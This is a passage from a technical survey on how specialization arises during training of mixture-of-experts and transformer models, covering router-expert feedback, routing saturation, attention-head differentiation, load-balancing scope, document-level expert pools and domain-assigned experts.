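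The number of experts may also matter. The clearest examples of experts that specialize in a subfield come from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, while the clearest evidence of experts that handle unrelated topics comes from models with 32 and 64. A layer with more experts has room for narrower roles. Qwen3-30B-A3B also had the highest scores in the labeling study by Herbst and colleagues. But nobody has yet run RouterInterp on that model or split the outputs of OLMoE's experts latent by latent, so the difference could come from the methods rather than the number of experts.

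## How specialization appears during training

Two neurons in the same layer that start with identical weights stay identical, because they receive the same inputs and affect the loss in the same way, so they get the same updates. The same is true of two attention heads. Designers avoid this by giving components different random weights at the start, and specialization grows out of those differences. Roles form gradually, so an auditor who records what each component does too early in training may have an outdated record by the end.

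### How a small lead grows

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, designed a loss that makes experts compete for training cases. A gating network, the forerunner of today's router, gives each expert $i$ a probability $p_i$. If $d$ is the correct output and $o_i$ is the expert's output, the loss is

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}$$

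The loss is low if an expert that the gate favors comes close to the correct output. The expert's share of the sum is its responsibility for the case:

$$h_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert d - o_j \rVert^2}}$$

Each training step moves expert $i$'s output toward the correct output in proportion to $h_i$ times the remaining gap. It also raises or lowers the gate's score for that expert in proportion to $h_i - p_i$.

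Suppose two experts have equal gate probabilities and squared errors of 0.9 and 1.1 on a training case. The exponentials of minus half these errors are 0.638 and 0.577, so Expert 1 has 52.5 percent of the responsibility, and the gap between its output and the target shrinks by a slightly larger fraction with each update. Once the errors are 0.4 and 1.0, its responsibility is about 57 percent, even if the gate probabilities are still equal.

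Expert 1's lead can grow because a small expert cannot fit every case. While Expert 1 improves on this case, Expert 2's weights move toward fitting the cases on which it has the larger share. If this were the only case to learn and the gate were fixed, both experts would approach the correct output at nearly the same rate, and their shares would drift back to 50 percent as both errors vanished. Training the gate widens the lead, because it raises Expert 1's probability whenever Expert 1's responsibility exceeds that probability. If the gate had reached 60 percent for Expert 1 by the time the errors were 0.4 and 1.0, Expert 1's responsibility would be 67 percent instead of 57.

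Jacobs and colleagues tested the procedure on telling vowels apart. It split the task into parts that very simple experts could handle, and it learned about twice as fast as an ordinary network. In a small replication, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, front vowels such as "ee" went to different experts from back vowels such as "ah". The mixture was more accurate on average than a single network of the same size, but the replication did not reproduce the gain in speed.

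In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, a companion study of vowels, Nowlan and Hinton (1990) found that the gate's input also strongly influenced how the experts divided the task.

### When a router finds clusters in the data

Later theoretical work examines when this kind of competition recovers groups that exist in the data. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) analyzes examples that each contain one signal for their cluster and another for their label. Early in training, one neuron in each expert aligns with the label signal of one cluster, and this alignment grows steadily. The expert's alignment with everything else stays about as small as it was at the start. The router learns the cluster signal and little of the label signal.

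*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) divides the process into four stages:

1. By chance, some neuron in an expert starts out better aligned with one cluster's task than the other neurons are.
2. That neuron begins to learn the task, while the others make almost no progress.
3. The router learns to send the cluster's examples to the experts that have begun to learn its task.
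4. Those experts learn the task fully, with no interference from other clusters.

In this account, the experts begin to specialize before the router learns to send them matching inputs. The proof assumes that the experts' weights are reset between the third and fourth stages, which does not happen in ordinary training. Both papers also assume that the data fall into distinct clusters, but subjects in ordinary text overlap.

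### Why routers and experts come to match

Current language models use a different loss from the 1991 one. Their MoE layers add up the selected experts' outputs, so the loss depends on the combined result. An expert gets no update from a token that the router did not send to it. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows how a router and its experts still come to match.

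Write $w_i$ for expert $i$'s row of the router matrix and $g_{i,j}$ for the gate weights of neuron $j$ inside that expert. For a token with hidden state $x$ that the router sends to expert $i$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{w_i} L = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{g_{i,j}} L = \delta_{i,j}\, x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,j}$ are single numbers. Both sets of weights therefore move along the same direction $x$. Over many steps of plain gradient descent, each adds up a weighted sum of the hidden states that the expert has processed.

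This creates a new kind of feedback, in which a successful assignment makes similar tokens more likely to go to the same expert. If an update adds $0.01x$ to the router row, a later token $y$ gains $0.01\,(x \cdot y)$ in its score for that expert. A token with $x \cdot y = 5$ gains 0.05, and a token at right angles to $x$ gains nothing. The two coefficients can have opposite signs, so the router row may turn toward $x$ while a neuron's weights turn away from it. The theory therefore predicts strong, but not necessarily positive, responses from the neurons.

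Ahrac and colleagues found that the higher an expert's router score for a token, the more strongly its neurons responded to that token in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tested the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. In OLMoE, the correlation was already present after 5,000 training steps, the earliest point they measured. In a smaller model they trained themselves, it rose early in training and then partly declined.

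They also tested whether experts use the direction that the router reads. They removed that direction from the experts' inputs, one layer at a time, while keeping the choice of experts and their weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions.

If a router row is mainly a summary of past tokens, a simple average should route tokens almost as well. The researchers replaced the learned rows with running averages of the hidden states that each expert had processed, and trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 15.40, against 15.01 with a learned router, which means the typical probability of the correct token was only about 2.5 percent lower. The averages did worst on rare tokens and on tokens close to the border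 between experts, so a learned router seems to capture some information about these tokens that the averages miss. The usual load-balancing loss does not strengthen the match between router rows and their experts, since it updates every row on every token and makes the rows nearly three times as similar to each other.

### Routing settles early

To see when routing settles, Muennighoff and colleagues compared the experts that OLMoE chose at various points in pretraining with its choices at the end. They defined router saturation as

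$$\text{saturation}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathcal{E}_n^{(t)} \cap \mathcal{E}_n^{(T)}|}{k}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_n^{(t)}$ is the set of $k$ experts chosen for token $n$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the end of pretraining. Random choices would again give 12.5 percent.

After 1 percent of pretraining, or 20 billion tokens, saturation had reached about 60 percent in the most settled layers, so nearly five of the eight experts selected were already the final ones. After 40 percent of pretraining, it had reached about 80 percent. Later layers settled sooner, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The highest-scoring expert also took longer to settle than the top eight as a group, so the router was still reordering experts within a fairly stable set.

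*FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model with 10.3 billion parameters. Saturation rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and passed 70 percent in most layers by the middle of training. Deeper layers again settled faster. Unlike in OLMoE, saturation was higher for the top one or two experts than for the top eight, so there may be no general rule about which choices settle first.

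*FLAME-MoE* also tracks how often particular tokens go to particular experts. For each expert, it selects the two tokens most specific to that expert at the end of training and finds that their specificity scores rose over time. This is weaker evidence of growing specialization than it looks, because tokens selected for high final scores tend to have lower scores earlier in training, even if the average token shows no trend.

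### Neurons keep changing inside stable experts

A router can keep sending input to the same expert while that expert changes internally. Zhou and colleagues tracked the importance of individual neurons through training, using the score from their study of domains. They ranked all the neurons in a layer at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and correlated the rankings of neighboring checkpoints. They did the same for experts, scoring each expert by the sum of its neurons' scores.

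| Comparison | Neurons | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, neighboring pretraining checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| OpenMoE, neighboring pretraining checkpoints | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| OLMoE, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Instella, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Even with a correlation of 0.94 at each step, changes in the ranking accumulate. If each step changed the ranking independently, 17 steps at 0.94 would bring the correlation down to about 0.35, while 17 steps at 0.99 would leave it at 0.84. The measured correlation between OLMoE's first and last pretraining checkpoints was 0.34 for neurons, and OpenMoE's was 0.45, so most of the early order of importance had disappeared by the end.

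Part of the gap between neurons and experts arises because an expert's score adds up the scores of many neurons. When some neurons gain importance while others lose it, the changes partly cancel in the total. Someone who tracks only experts will therefore miss most of the change, and the gap does not mean that experts resist change in some way that neurons do not.

Shifts in routing could also have reordered the neurons, since each neuron's score includes routing weight. To check this, the researchers selected periods in which at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts but the correlation between neuron rankings fell below 0.90. OLMoE had 240 such periods, and 209 of them met both conditions again when the researchers repeated the measurement on new text. In all 209, changes within experts outweighed changes in the experts' total importance.

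The broad grouping by domain appeared much sooner than the final rankings. After 20 billion tokens, the important neurons for two samples from the same domain already overlapped far more than those for two samples from different domains, and this remained true for the rest of training. So a model can have a recognizable set of neurons for medicine throughout training, even as individual neurons join and leave it.

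The rankings of neurons and experts changed noticeably during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. They barely changed in later stages, such as training on human preferences, where median correlations stayed above 0.997 for both. These small changes had little consistent direction across texts.

### Attention heads separate in stages

Early in training, different layers learn much the same thing. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward blocks and very small initial weights. For a limited number of steps, the weights in every layer stay close to the same simple statistics of the training text, such as which tokens tend to follow which others. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the value weights but multiplies the query and key weights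 by about 16, so the query and key weights are tiny at first and become comparable in size only later. Layers start to differ only after this phase.

Sagitova and colleagues studied a model that shows how heads within one layer specialize. Each input is a sequence of random vectors, one of which also carries a signal, and the heads must find that vector. In one version of the model, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random between sequences. Every head can detect the constant part. But a head that detects the flipping part when it is positive will not detect it when it is negative, so the heads do better if some detect the positive sign and others the negative.

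All the heads first learn the constant part together. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, this began after about one unit of time, while the heads did not separate until about ten. The delay arises because a head's alignment with a new signal grows in proportion to its current size. Near the start it is roughly

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves downward in the signal's direction. In 10,000 dimensions, a random alignment starts at about 0.01, and it takes a time of $4.6/C$ to grow a hundredfold. In a million dimensions it starts at about 0.001 and needs to grow a thousandfold, which takes $6.9/C$. For most of that time, hardly any change is visible in the loss, and then the heads separate quickly.

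When there are several signals of different strengths, the heads learn the strongest first. With two signals and four heads, the heads learned the four combinations of the signals' signs, so even in this very clean setting each head responded to both signals. Some heads started toward one combination and later moved to another.

Redundant heads add noise in this model, but in other solvable models, where heads learn a regression from examples in the input, redundant heads become harmless as training continues. The harm from redundant heads therefore depends on the task.

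### How much data heads need to specialize

In ordinary training, a model sees more data with each update, so a head that appears late might need more updates or more examples. Catteau and colleagues separated these two explanations by training a similar model to completion on fixed datasets with different ratios $\alpha = N/D$, where $N$ is the number of sequences and $D$ is the number of dimensions.

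Heads aligned with the flipping signal only above a sharp threshold. With several signals, each had its own threshold, and the strongest needed the least data. When the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights is very strong, the threshold for the first signal is

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

with the same $C$ as in the growth formula. A signal with twice the curvature would need half as much data and also half as much training time. Some of the sudden changes seen during training may thus reflect how much data the model has seen, as well as how long the optimizer takes.

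The researchers then looked for a threshold in a real language model. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five runs per size. To measure specialization, they counted how often a head attended most strongly from a word to that word's grammatical parent, such as from "the" to "cat" in "the cat", across 1,000 newspaper sentences with marked grammar. The best head's score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes. Models trained on small datasets began to overfit early and never showed the sudden improvement that accompanied syntactic heads in models trained on larger datasets.

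This supports the idea of a threshold, but it matches the theory only loosely. The score depends on the best head alone, so it shows that a syntactic head has appeared but not that the other heads have taken different roles. The four most common grammatical relations also appeared at about the same dataset size, whereas the theory would allow a separate threshold for each. Because the researchers stopped each run at its lowest validation error, the amount of data needed also depended partly on the learning rate.

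### Heads that change roles

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed individual heads in a small language model with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. They held the rest of the model fixed, made many small random changes to one head's weights and measured the average rise in loss:

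$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

Here $w^*$ is the model's actual weights, $w$ is a nearby version with one head altered, and $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the random changes favor low loss. A high result from the formula means that the head's weights must be set precisely, which suggests that the head stores more information.

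The heads had similar values early in training, and their curves then separated. Grouping the curves by shape alone gave the same groups as sorting the heads by what they did at the end of training. Heads with simple tasks had low values. These included induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict the next one. Heads that had memorized many common word sequences had high values. The researchers say the absolute values may be inaccurate, but they expect the order of the heads to be right.

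Two induction heads ended training with nearly the same score on general text, but one scored clearly higher on computer code. With that head switched off, the worst-affected predictions involved punctuation and code-like structure more often than they did with the other head switched off. The two heads therefore performed the same operation but had partly specialized in different kinds of text.

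Some heads also changed function completely. At about 8,500 steps, the heads that later became induction heads or attended to the previous token were still helping to predict simple word sequences, so labels that were correct at that point would have been wrong by the end of training.

### Pressure to use fewer weights

The training objective can also encourage specialization directly. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on five calculations at once, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a(a+b)$. They added a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which tends to push unneeded weights to zero. They then estimated how much each weight mattered for each calculation and scored each layer by how far its important weights were concentrated on a single calculation.

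In the deepest of the three layers the researchers examined, the median score after 5,000 passes through the data was 0.28 without the penalty, and 0.48, 0.88 and 0.87 at penalty strengths of 1, 5 and 10. At strength 5, the score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes to 0.88 after 5,000, so specialization kept growing well into training. The first layer remained largely shared. When the researchers kept only the weights important for one calculation and set the others to zero, the network still did that calculation well but did worse on the other calculations.

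The experiment varied the penalty directly, so it is good evidence that pressure toward sparse weights causes specialization in these networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, partly because each calculation had its own set of outputs, which gives the last layers an obvious way to specialize. The result also depended on the type of penalty. A penalty on the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without removing them, produced much less specialization. Large language models usually train with weight decay, as OLMoE did, which is closer to the squared penalty.

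### When a map of components stays accurate

A map of which experts run on which tokens becomes fairly accurate early in training. But 40 percent of the way through OLMoE's pretraining, about one in five expert selections would still change by the end, and more would change in layers that settle more slowly. A label such as "often runs on French text" could stay correct despite that much change, but a finding that the expert never runs on some kind of text might not. Descriptions of what happens inside an expert become outdated sooner than its routing label, because its neurons keep swapping roles while the router continues to select it.

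The safest time to map neurons is after supervised fine-tuning, although further training can still make the map inaccurate, as it changed the language preferences of Nemotron's experts. A map also doesn't apply to another training run, because different random starting weights can give the same role to a different component.

Before reusing old labels, an auditor could compare neuron rankings on the same text before and after a model update. A high correlation would show that most of the labels still hold, but it could easily miss a new behavior carried by a few neurons. In a layer with 98,304 neurons, like those of Qwen3-30B-A3B, ten neurons could move from the bottom of the ranking to the top and lower the rank correlation by only about 0.0006.

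## How load balancing and document-level routing change what experts specialize in

The amount of text over which engineers compute the load-balancing loss affects how far experts come to specialize in topics.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using this loss. First, without it, the feedback described in the previous section can leave a few experts processing most of the input. Second, balancing the load makes large models faster, because they keep different experts on different processors and a layer cannot finish until its busiest processor does.

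### One division of labor, two values of the loss

The usual load-balancing loss for a layer with $N$ experts is

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens in a batch for which the router picks expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Gradient descent cannot act on $f_i$, which is a count, so it lowers the loss by changing $P_i$. The slope for each expert is $N f_i$, so the busiest experts get the strongest push downward.

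Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. The router sends all code to Expert 1, all law to Expert 2, all medicine to Expert 3 and all fiction to Expert 4, each with a probability of 1.

| Text in the batch | $f_i$ and $P_i$ for the four experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Equal parts of all four domains | 0.25 each | 4 × (4 × 0.0625) = 1 |

The router behaves identically in both rows. With only code in the batch, the loss is at its maximum, and training pushes the router to spread code over the other experts. With all four domains in the batch, the loss is 1, the value for perfectly even use. Its slope is then the same for every expert, so it doesn't push the router to change.

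If each expert instead handled one class of words, and each class made up a quarter of any text, the loss would be 1 for both batches. Balancing over single-domain batches therefore favors experts that specialize in something every document contains, such as nouns or prepositions, over experts that specialize in particular kinds of documents.

Such batches are common. Training spreads each batch over many processors, and each processor handles a micro-batch of a few sequences, often from a single domain. Qiu and colleagues report that most open training software computed the load-balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and averaged the results. Balancing can therefore apply to far fewer tokens than the full batch contains. According to Ryan Wang and colleagues, who trained EMO, OLMoE's developers balanced over micro-batches, not over their full batches of 4 million tokens.

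### Balancing over more diverse text

Qiu and colleagues add up the selection counts from all processors before computing the loss. Each processor then combines the shared $f_i$ with its own $P_i$. In the example, a processor that receives only code has $f_i = 0.25$ for every expert and $P_1 = 1$, giving a loss of $4 \times 0.25 \times 1 = 1$. The processors only need to exchange one number per expert. If there are too few processors to hold the whole batch at once, keeping a running count as they process it in parts gives nearly the same result.

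They trained models of three sizes from scratch. The table shows perplexity on held-out text and, in brackets, the number of sequences used for balancing.

| Total parameters (active) | Training tokens | Narrow balancing | Wide balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion (0.6 billion) | 120 billion | 8.167 (4) | 8.038 (512) |
| 15 billion (2.5 billion) | 400 billion | 5.778 (16) | 5.603 (512) |
| 43 billion (6.6 billion) | 120 billion | 5.862 (8) | 5.779 (128, plus a running count) |

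In the first row, wide balancing raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.6 percent. In a longer run of the small model, perplexity fell steadily as balancing widened from two sequences to 512, and most of the drop came by 128.

Wider balancing also changed which experts ran. With balancing within micro-batches, no expert ran on more than 15 percent of the tokens from code, mathematics or English literature, and rates differed little between these domains. With wide balancing, many experts ran on more than 20 percent of mathematics tokens. If all experts were used equally, each would run on 6.25 percent of tokens in the smallest model and 2.5 percent in the other two. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequent experts, which hardly overlapped with the most frequent experts for code. The researchers acknowledge that these selection rates are most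 of their evidence of specialization.

A batch of 512 sequences contains more tokens than a batch of four, and more varied ones, so the gain could have come just from a less noisy estimate of $f_i$. To check this, Qiu and colleagues computed $f_i$ from a random sample of the full batch that had only as many tokens as a micro-batch. The small model's perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as the 8.038 with the full batch, so nearly all the improvement came from the greater variety of tokens.

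Weakening the penalty did not help much. With micro-batches, halving its weight lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and reducing it to an eighth gave 8.159. Counting selections over the full batch instead of micro-batches also helped another method, which balances experts by adjusting a constant in each expert's score. Its perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080.

The timing of the switch also matters. In the longer training run, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing throughout and 7.199 with wide balancing throughout. Switching from narrow to wide after 10 percent of training gave 7.283, a little over half of the possible gain, and switching halfway gave 7.322. This fits the earlier finding that routers settle early. Switching from wide to narrow halfway gave 7.373, losing nearly the whole benefit.

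Wide balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8 percent. Communication accounted for about 1 percentage point of that, and most of the rest came from experts that were temporarily overloaded on some processors. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and raised perplexity only slightly, from 5.779 to 5.795.

Balancing load over small groups of tokens does not rule out topical specialization. OLMoE has a first-layer expert that runs on nearly all arXiv tokens, although its developers apparently balanced load over micro-batches. The balancing penalty is only one part of the training loss, so experts can still specialize by topic if that improves prediction enough.

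### Why balancing hides what a batch has in common

Xi Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of this effect. They write each hidden state in a batch as

$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all tokens share and the remainders $\xi_i$ average to zero. They also simplify the loss to the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even split. If the router's scores $z_e$ are small, the softmax over $E$ experts is nearly linear:

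$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_e \approx \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{E}\,(z_e - \bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average score. Averaging over the batch cancels the $\xi_i$, so the loss depends only on the scores that come from $\mu$. With $w_e$ as expert $e$'s row of the router matrix, it becomes

$$L \approx \frac{1}{E^2} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left(w_e \cdot \mu - \overline{w \cdot \mu}\right)^2$$

This is zero only if $\mu$ adds the same amount to every expert's score, and so cannot affect which experts the router picks. Suppose instead that $\mu$ adds 0.4 to Expert 1's score and nothing to the other three. The average probabilities are then about 0.325 for Expert 1 and 0.225 for each of the rest, and balancing them means making $\mu$ add the same amount to all four scores.

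In a batch that contains only code, the shared part $\mu$ includes whatever distinguishes code from other text, so balancing trains the router not to respond to it. In a mixed batch, much of that information is in the $\xi_i$, which the router can still use. Xi Wang and colleagues also point out that $\mu$ changes from one small batch to the next, which could prevent the router from finding informative directions.

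The proof assumes a router trained only for balance. Real routers also learn from prediction errors, so the researchers expect them to respond less to the shared part without ignoring it completely. They found this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss. Hidden states in its deeper layers have a strong common direction, and the router responds less to that direction than to the next two. Two models trained without such a loss did not show this pattern, but they were also trained with a different optimizer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

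### A shared pool of experts for each document

Balancing over diverse text permits a division by topic but does not require one. EMO adds a rule that encourages it. The rule relies on the fact that the tokens of a document usually concern the same subject. For each training document, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a pool size at random, from eight up to all 127 experts that the router can choose.
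2. Average the router's probabilities over all tokens in the document, and fill the pool with the experts that have the highest averages.
3. For each token, set the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, rescale the others to sum to one, and pick the highest.

Suppose a document has two tokens, its pool contains two of the four experts, and each token uses one expert from the pool. The router's probabilities for the four experts are 0.6, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05 for the first token, and 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second. The averages are 0.4, 0.1, 0.275 and 0.225, so the pool contains Experts 1 and 3, which have the two highest averages. Without the pool, the second token would have gone to Expert 4, but it goes to Expert 3 instead, with a rescaled probability of 0.6.

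This rule conflicts with narrow balancing, which would push each document's tokens to spread over many experts. Ryan Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable with micro-batch balancing and adopted the wider version. Experts can then be used evenly across the corpus while each document uses only some of them.

Varying the pool size randomly during training lets the model work with different numbers of experts. In shorter trial runs, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6 percent on MMLU when restricted to 32 experts, but only 33.6 percent with all of them. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 percent with 32 experts and 38.1 percent with all of them.

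### Keeping only the experts for a subject

To test whether EMO's experts form usable groups, the researchers ranked the experts in each layer by their average router probability on sample questions from one subject, then kept only the highest-ranked ones. With 32 of 128 experts left, EMO's average MMLU score fell from 42.8 to 41.4 percent, and with 16 it fell to 39.9. Across the subjects tested, EMO lost about 1 point with 25 percent of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5 percent, while a standard model trained on the same data lost more than 10 points at 25 percent and about 15 at 12.5 percent.

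Guessing would score about 25 percent on MMLU, so a 10-point drop would remove more than half of the standard model's margin over guessing, while EMO's 1.4-point drop removes about 8 percent. With only eight experts per layer, the standard model answered an arithmetic problem about hours of sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO solved it.

A single example question with worked demonstrations was enough to choose a good subset of experts, but random subsets quickly fell to chance as they shrank. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, which the averages above exclude, small subsets scored below small models trained from scratch. The researchers see this failure as further evidence that EMO's abilities are localized, since a broad mixture of questions has no matching group of experts.

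They also took the first 100 tokens from each of 12,000 documents and grouped tokens with similar router probabilities into 32 clusters. The clusters corresponded to word classes such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model, but to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics in EMO.

The training rule partly explains this result, because it makes tokens from the same document use the same experts. It does not require separate documents about health to share experts, so that part of the pattern emerged in training. A comparison of 24 human-labeled topics supports this. In the standard model, most pairs of topics used experts in similar proportions, with a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarity was often below 0.4 for unrelated topics, especially in later layers, and higher for related topics.

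The standard model seems to have used wide balancing too, since the researchers list micro-batch balancing among the outdated features of OLMoE. If so, diverse batches were not enough to produce topical clusters or usable subsets. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' results. They found stronger domain preferences but did not test whether topic or word class explained more of the routing.

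EMO's modularity had a small cost when all its experts were available.

| Test suite | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five question-answering tests | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The researchers describe the two models as matching in performance, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five suites. EMO also scored lower on the same four in another pair of models, trained on 130 billion tokens instead of 1 trillion, so the difference is probably not just noise.

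The researchers also tried applying the rule late in training. They took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only for the final 50 billion. When they kept 32 experts, its MMLU score fell from 42.3 to 38.8 percent. It lost more than EMO but much less than a standard model, so a late change in training can reorganize experts substantially even though routing usually settles early.

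### Training experts on labeled domains

Designers can also assign the domains themselves. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the feed-forward blocks from these copies and the original model into MoE layers with four experts, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the combined model on 80 billion more tokens so that the router could learn.

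Separate training made each copy better at its own subject but worse at others. For example, the code copy's score on a general trivia test fell from 58.5 to 29.9 percent. The combined model recovered from this and averaged 47.9 percent over all tests, compared with 40.7 for the original. A model that started from four identical copies and used slightly more computation averaged 47.3, so assigning domains in advance raised the average score only slightly.

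The experts only partly kept their original specialties during joint training. Without a balancing loss, the router relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. With balancing, the code expert became dominant for both code and mathematics, so labeling experts by their original training data would have misidentified where much of the mathematics was processed. Compared with the unbalanced model, accuracy on a programming test rose from 19.5 to 27.4 percent, while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 34.6 to 29.8 percent.

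*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps experts permanently separate so that organizations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner trains a new expert next to a frozen copy of the public model's feed-forward block. The attention layers are also frozen, so the new expert has to learn to work with the public model. Its router row starts as the average embedding of sample documents from the owner's data, and training adjusts it to compete with the public model's row. To combine the experts, the researchers stack these rows into one router and add a negative constant to each new expert's score, because the new experts have never competed with one another.

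With seven specialized datasets, including news, code and academic papers, the combined model had an average relative gain of 41 percent over the public model across 31 tasks. It also beat a standard MoE model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation.

Removing an expert from this model also removes the influence of its dataset, because no other weights were trained on that data. This is a much stronger guarantee than ablation gives for an ordinary MoE model. But it doesn't guarantee that the related ability disappears, since a model without the code expert could still write some code if the public training text contained programming examples.

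Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, use domain labels without giving each domain its own expert. They average the router's probabilities over the tokens of each domain in a batch and compare these averages in pairs. The extra loss is

$$L_{\text{divergence}} = -\operatorname{mean}_{j<k}\, \log D_{\text{JS}}(\bar p_j, \bar p_k)$$

where $\bar p_j$ is the average for domain $j$ and $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure used earlier to compare an expert's tokens with the layer's average. The loss falls as the domains' routing becomes more different.

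Li and colleagues show that the total diversity of routing is the sum of diversity between domains and diversity within them. Suppose two equally common domains share four experts, and each token goes to one expert with certainty. If both domains use all four experts evenly, the total is 2 bits, all of it within domains. If one domain evenly uses Experts 1 and 2 and the other evenly uses Experts 3 and 4, the total is still 2 bits, but 1 bit is now between domains. A balancing loss computed over the whole batch is the same in both cases, but the divergence loss is lower in the second.

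The training data was English, Chinese and mathematical text, labeled either by these three sources or by 49 finer topics. In the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, the average benchmark score rose from 35.59 to 36.34 with three labels and to 36.65 with 49. Half of the gain with 49 labels came from a single science test, where accuracy rose from 29.8 to 33.6 percent. That is an increase from 88 to 99 correct answers out of 295, which could easily be chance.

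The evidence of specialization is stronger. Shuffling the rows of the router matrix in one layer at a time sent tokens to the wrong experts. In most layers, this raised perplexity more in the models trained with the divergence loss, and the rise was particularly large in layer 4 of the 49-label model. Its experts were therefore less interchangeable, although this test alone does not show that they differed by topic.

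### Neuron groups that compete for images

Groups of neurons can also divide up the input without document boundaries, domain labels or a separate router. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) split one layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons. For each image, only the group with the strongest overall activation stayed on. An added loss favored both a clear winner for each image and even use of the groups over a batch of 128 images. Each batch contained many classes, so a group could specialize in some of those classes while use stayed even across the batch.

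On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the groups became much more closely associated with particular classes. The mutual information between an image's class and its winning group, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other, rose from 0.036 in an ordinary network to 0.649, out of a maximum of 1.386. Accuracy was 57.84 percent, compared with 58.77 percent in the ordinary network. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

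Ablation gave more mixed results. With competition, removing a group lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that used it most and 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0, but the gap in an ordinary network was almost the same, at 10.6. Competition made a clear difference only in the next layer, where the gap was 18.2 points with it and 6.8 without. Groups can therefore respond to quite different classes without being much more necessary for them.

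Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version with all the groups on. Which group was strongest still depended on the class, but the network did badly when they left only that group on at test time. Similarly, EMO's subsets work best when the model trains with restricted pools from the start. In both cases, training under the restriction made the selected parts usable without the rest.

### What designers specified and what training found

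The methods differ in how much of the division their designers specified.

| Method | Specified in advance | Found in training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide balancing | Even use over diverse text | Whether topics use different experts | 2.6–5.8% slower training in the largest model |
| EMO | A shared pool within each document | Which documents use similar experts | Slightly lower scores on four of five suites |
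| Branch-Train-MiX | Each expert's initial domain | Final routing and later changes to experts | Labeled data; 11.1 billion active parameters instead of 6.7 billion |
| FlexOlmo | Each expert's training data | Which tokens each expert receives | Separate datasets; 20 of 37 billion parameters active |
| Expert divergence learning | Different routing for labeled domains | Which experts each domain uses | Labeled data; about 2% slower training |
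| Competing neuron groups | One group per image, even use overall | Which classes share a group | About 1 point of accuracy |

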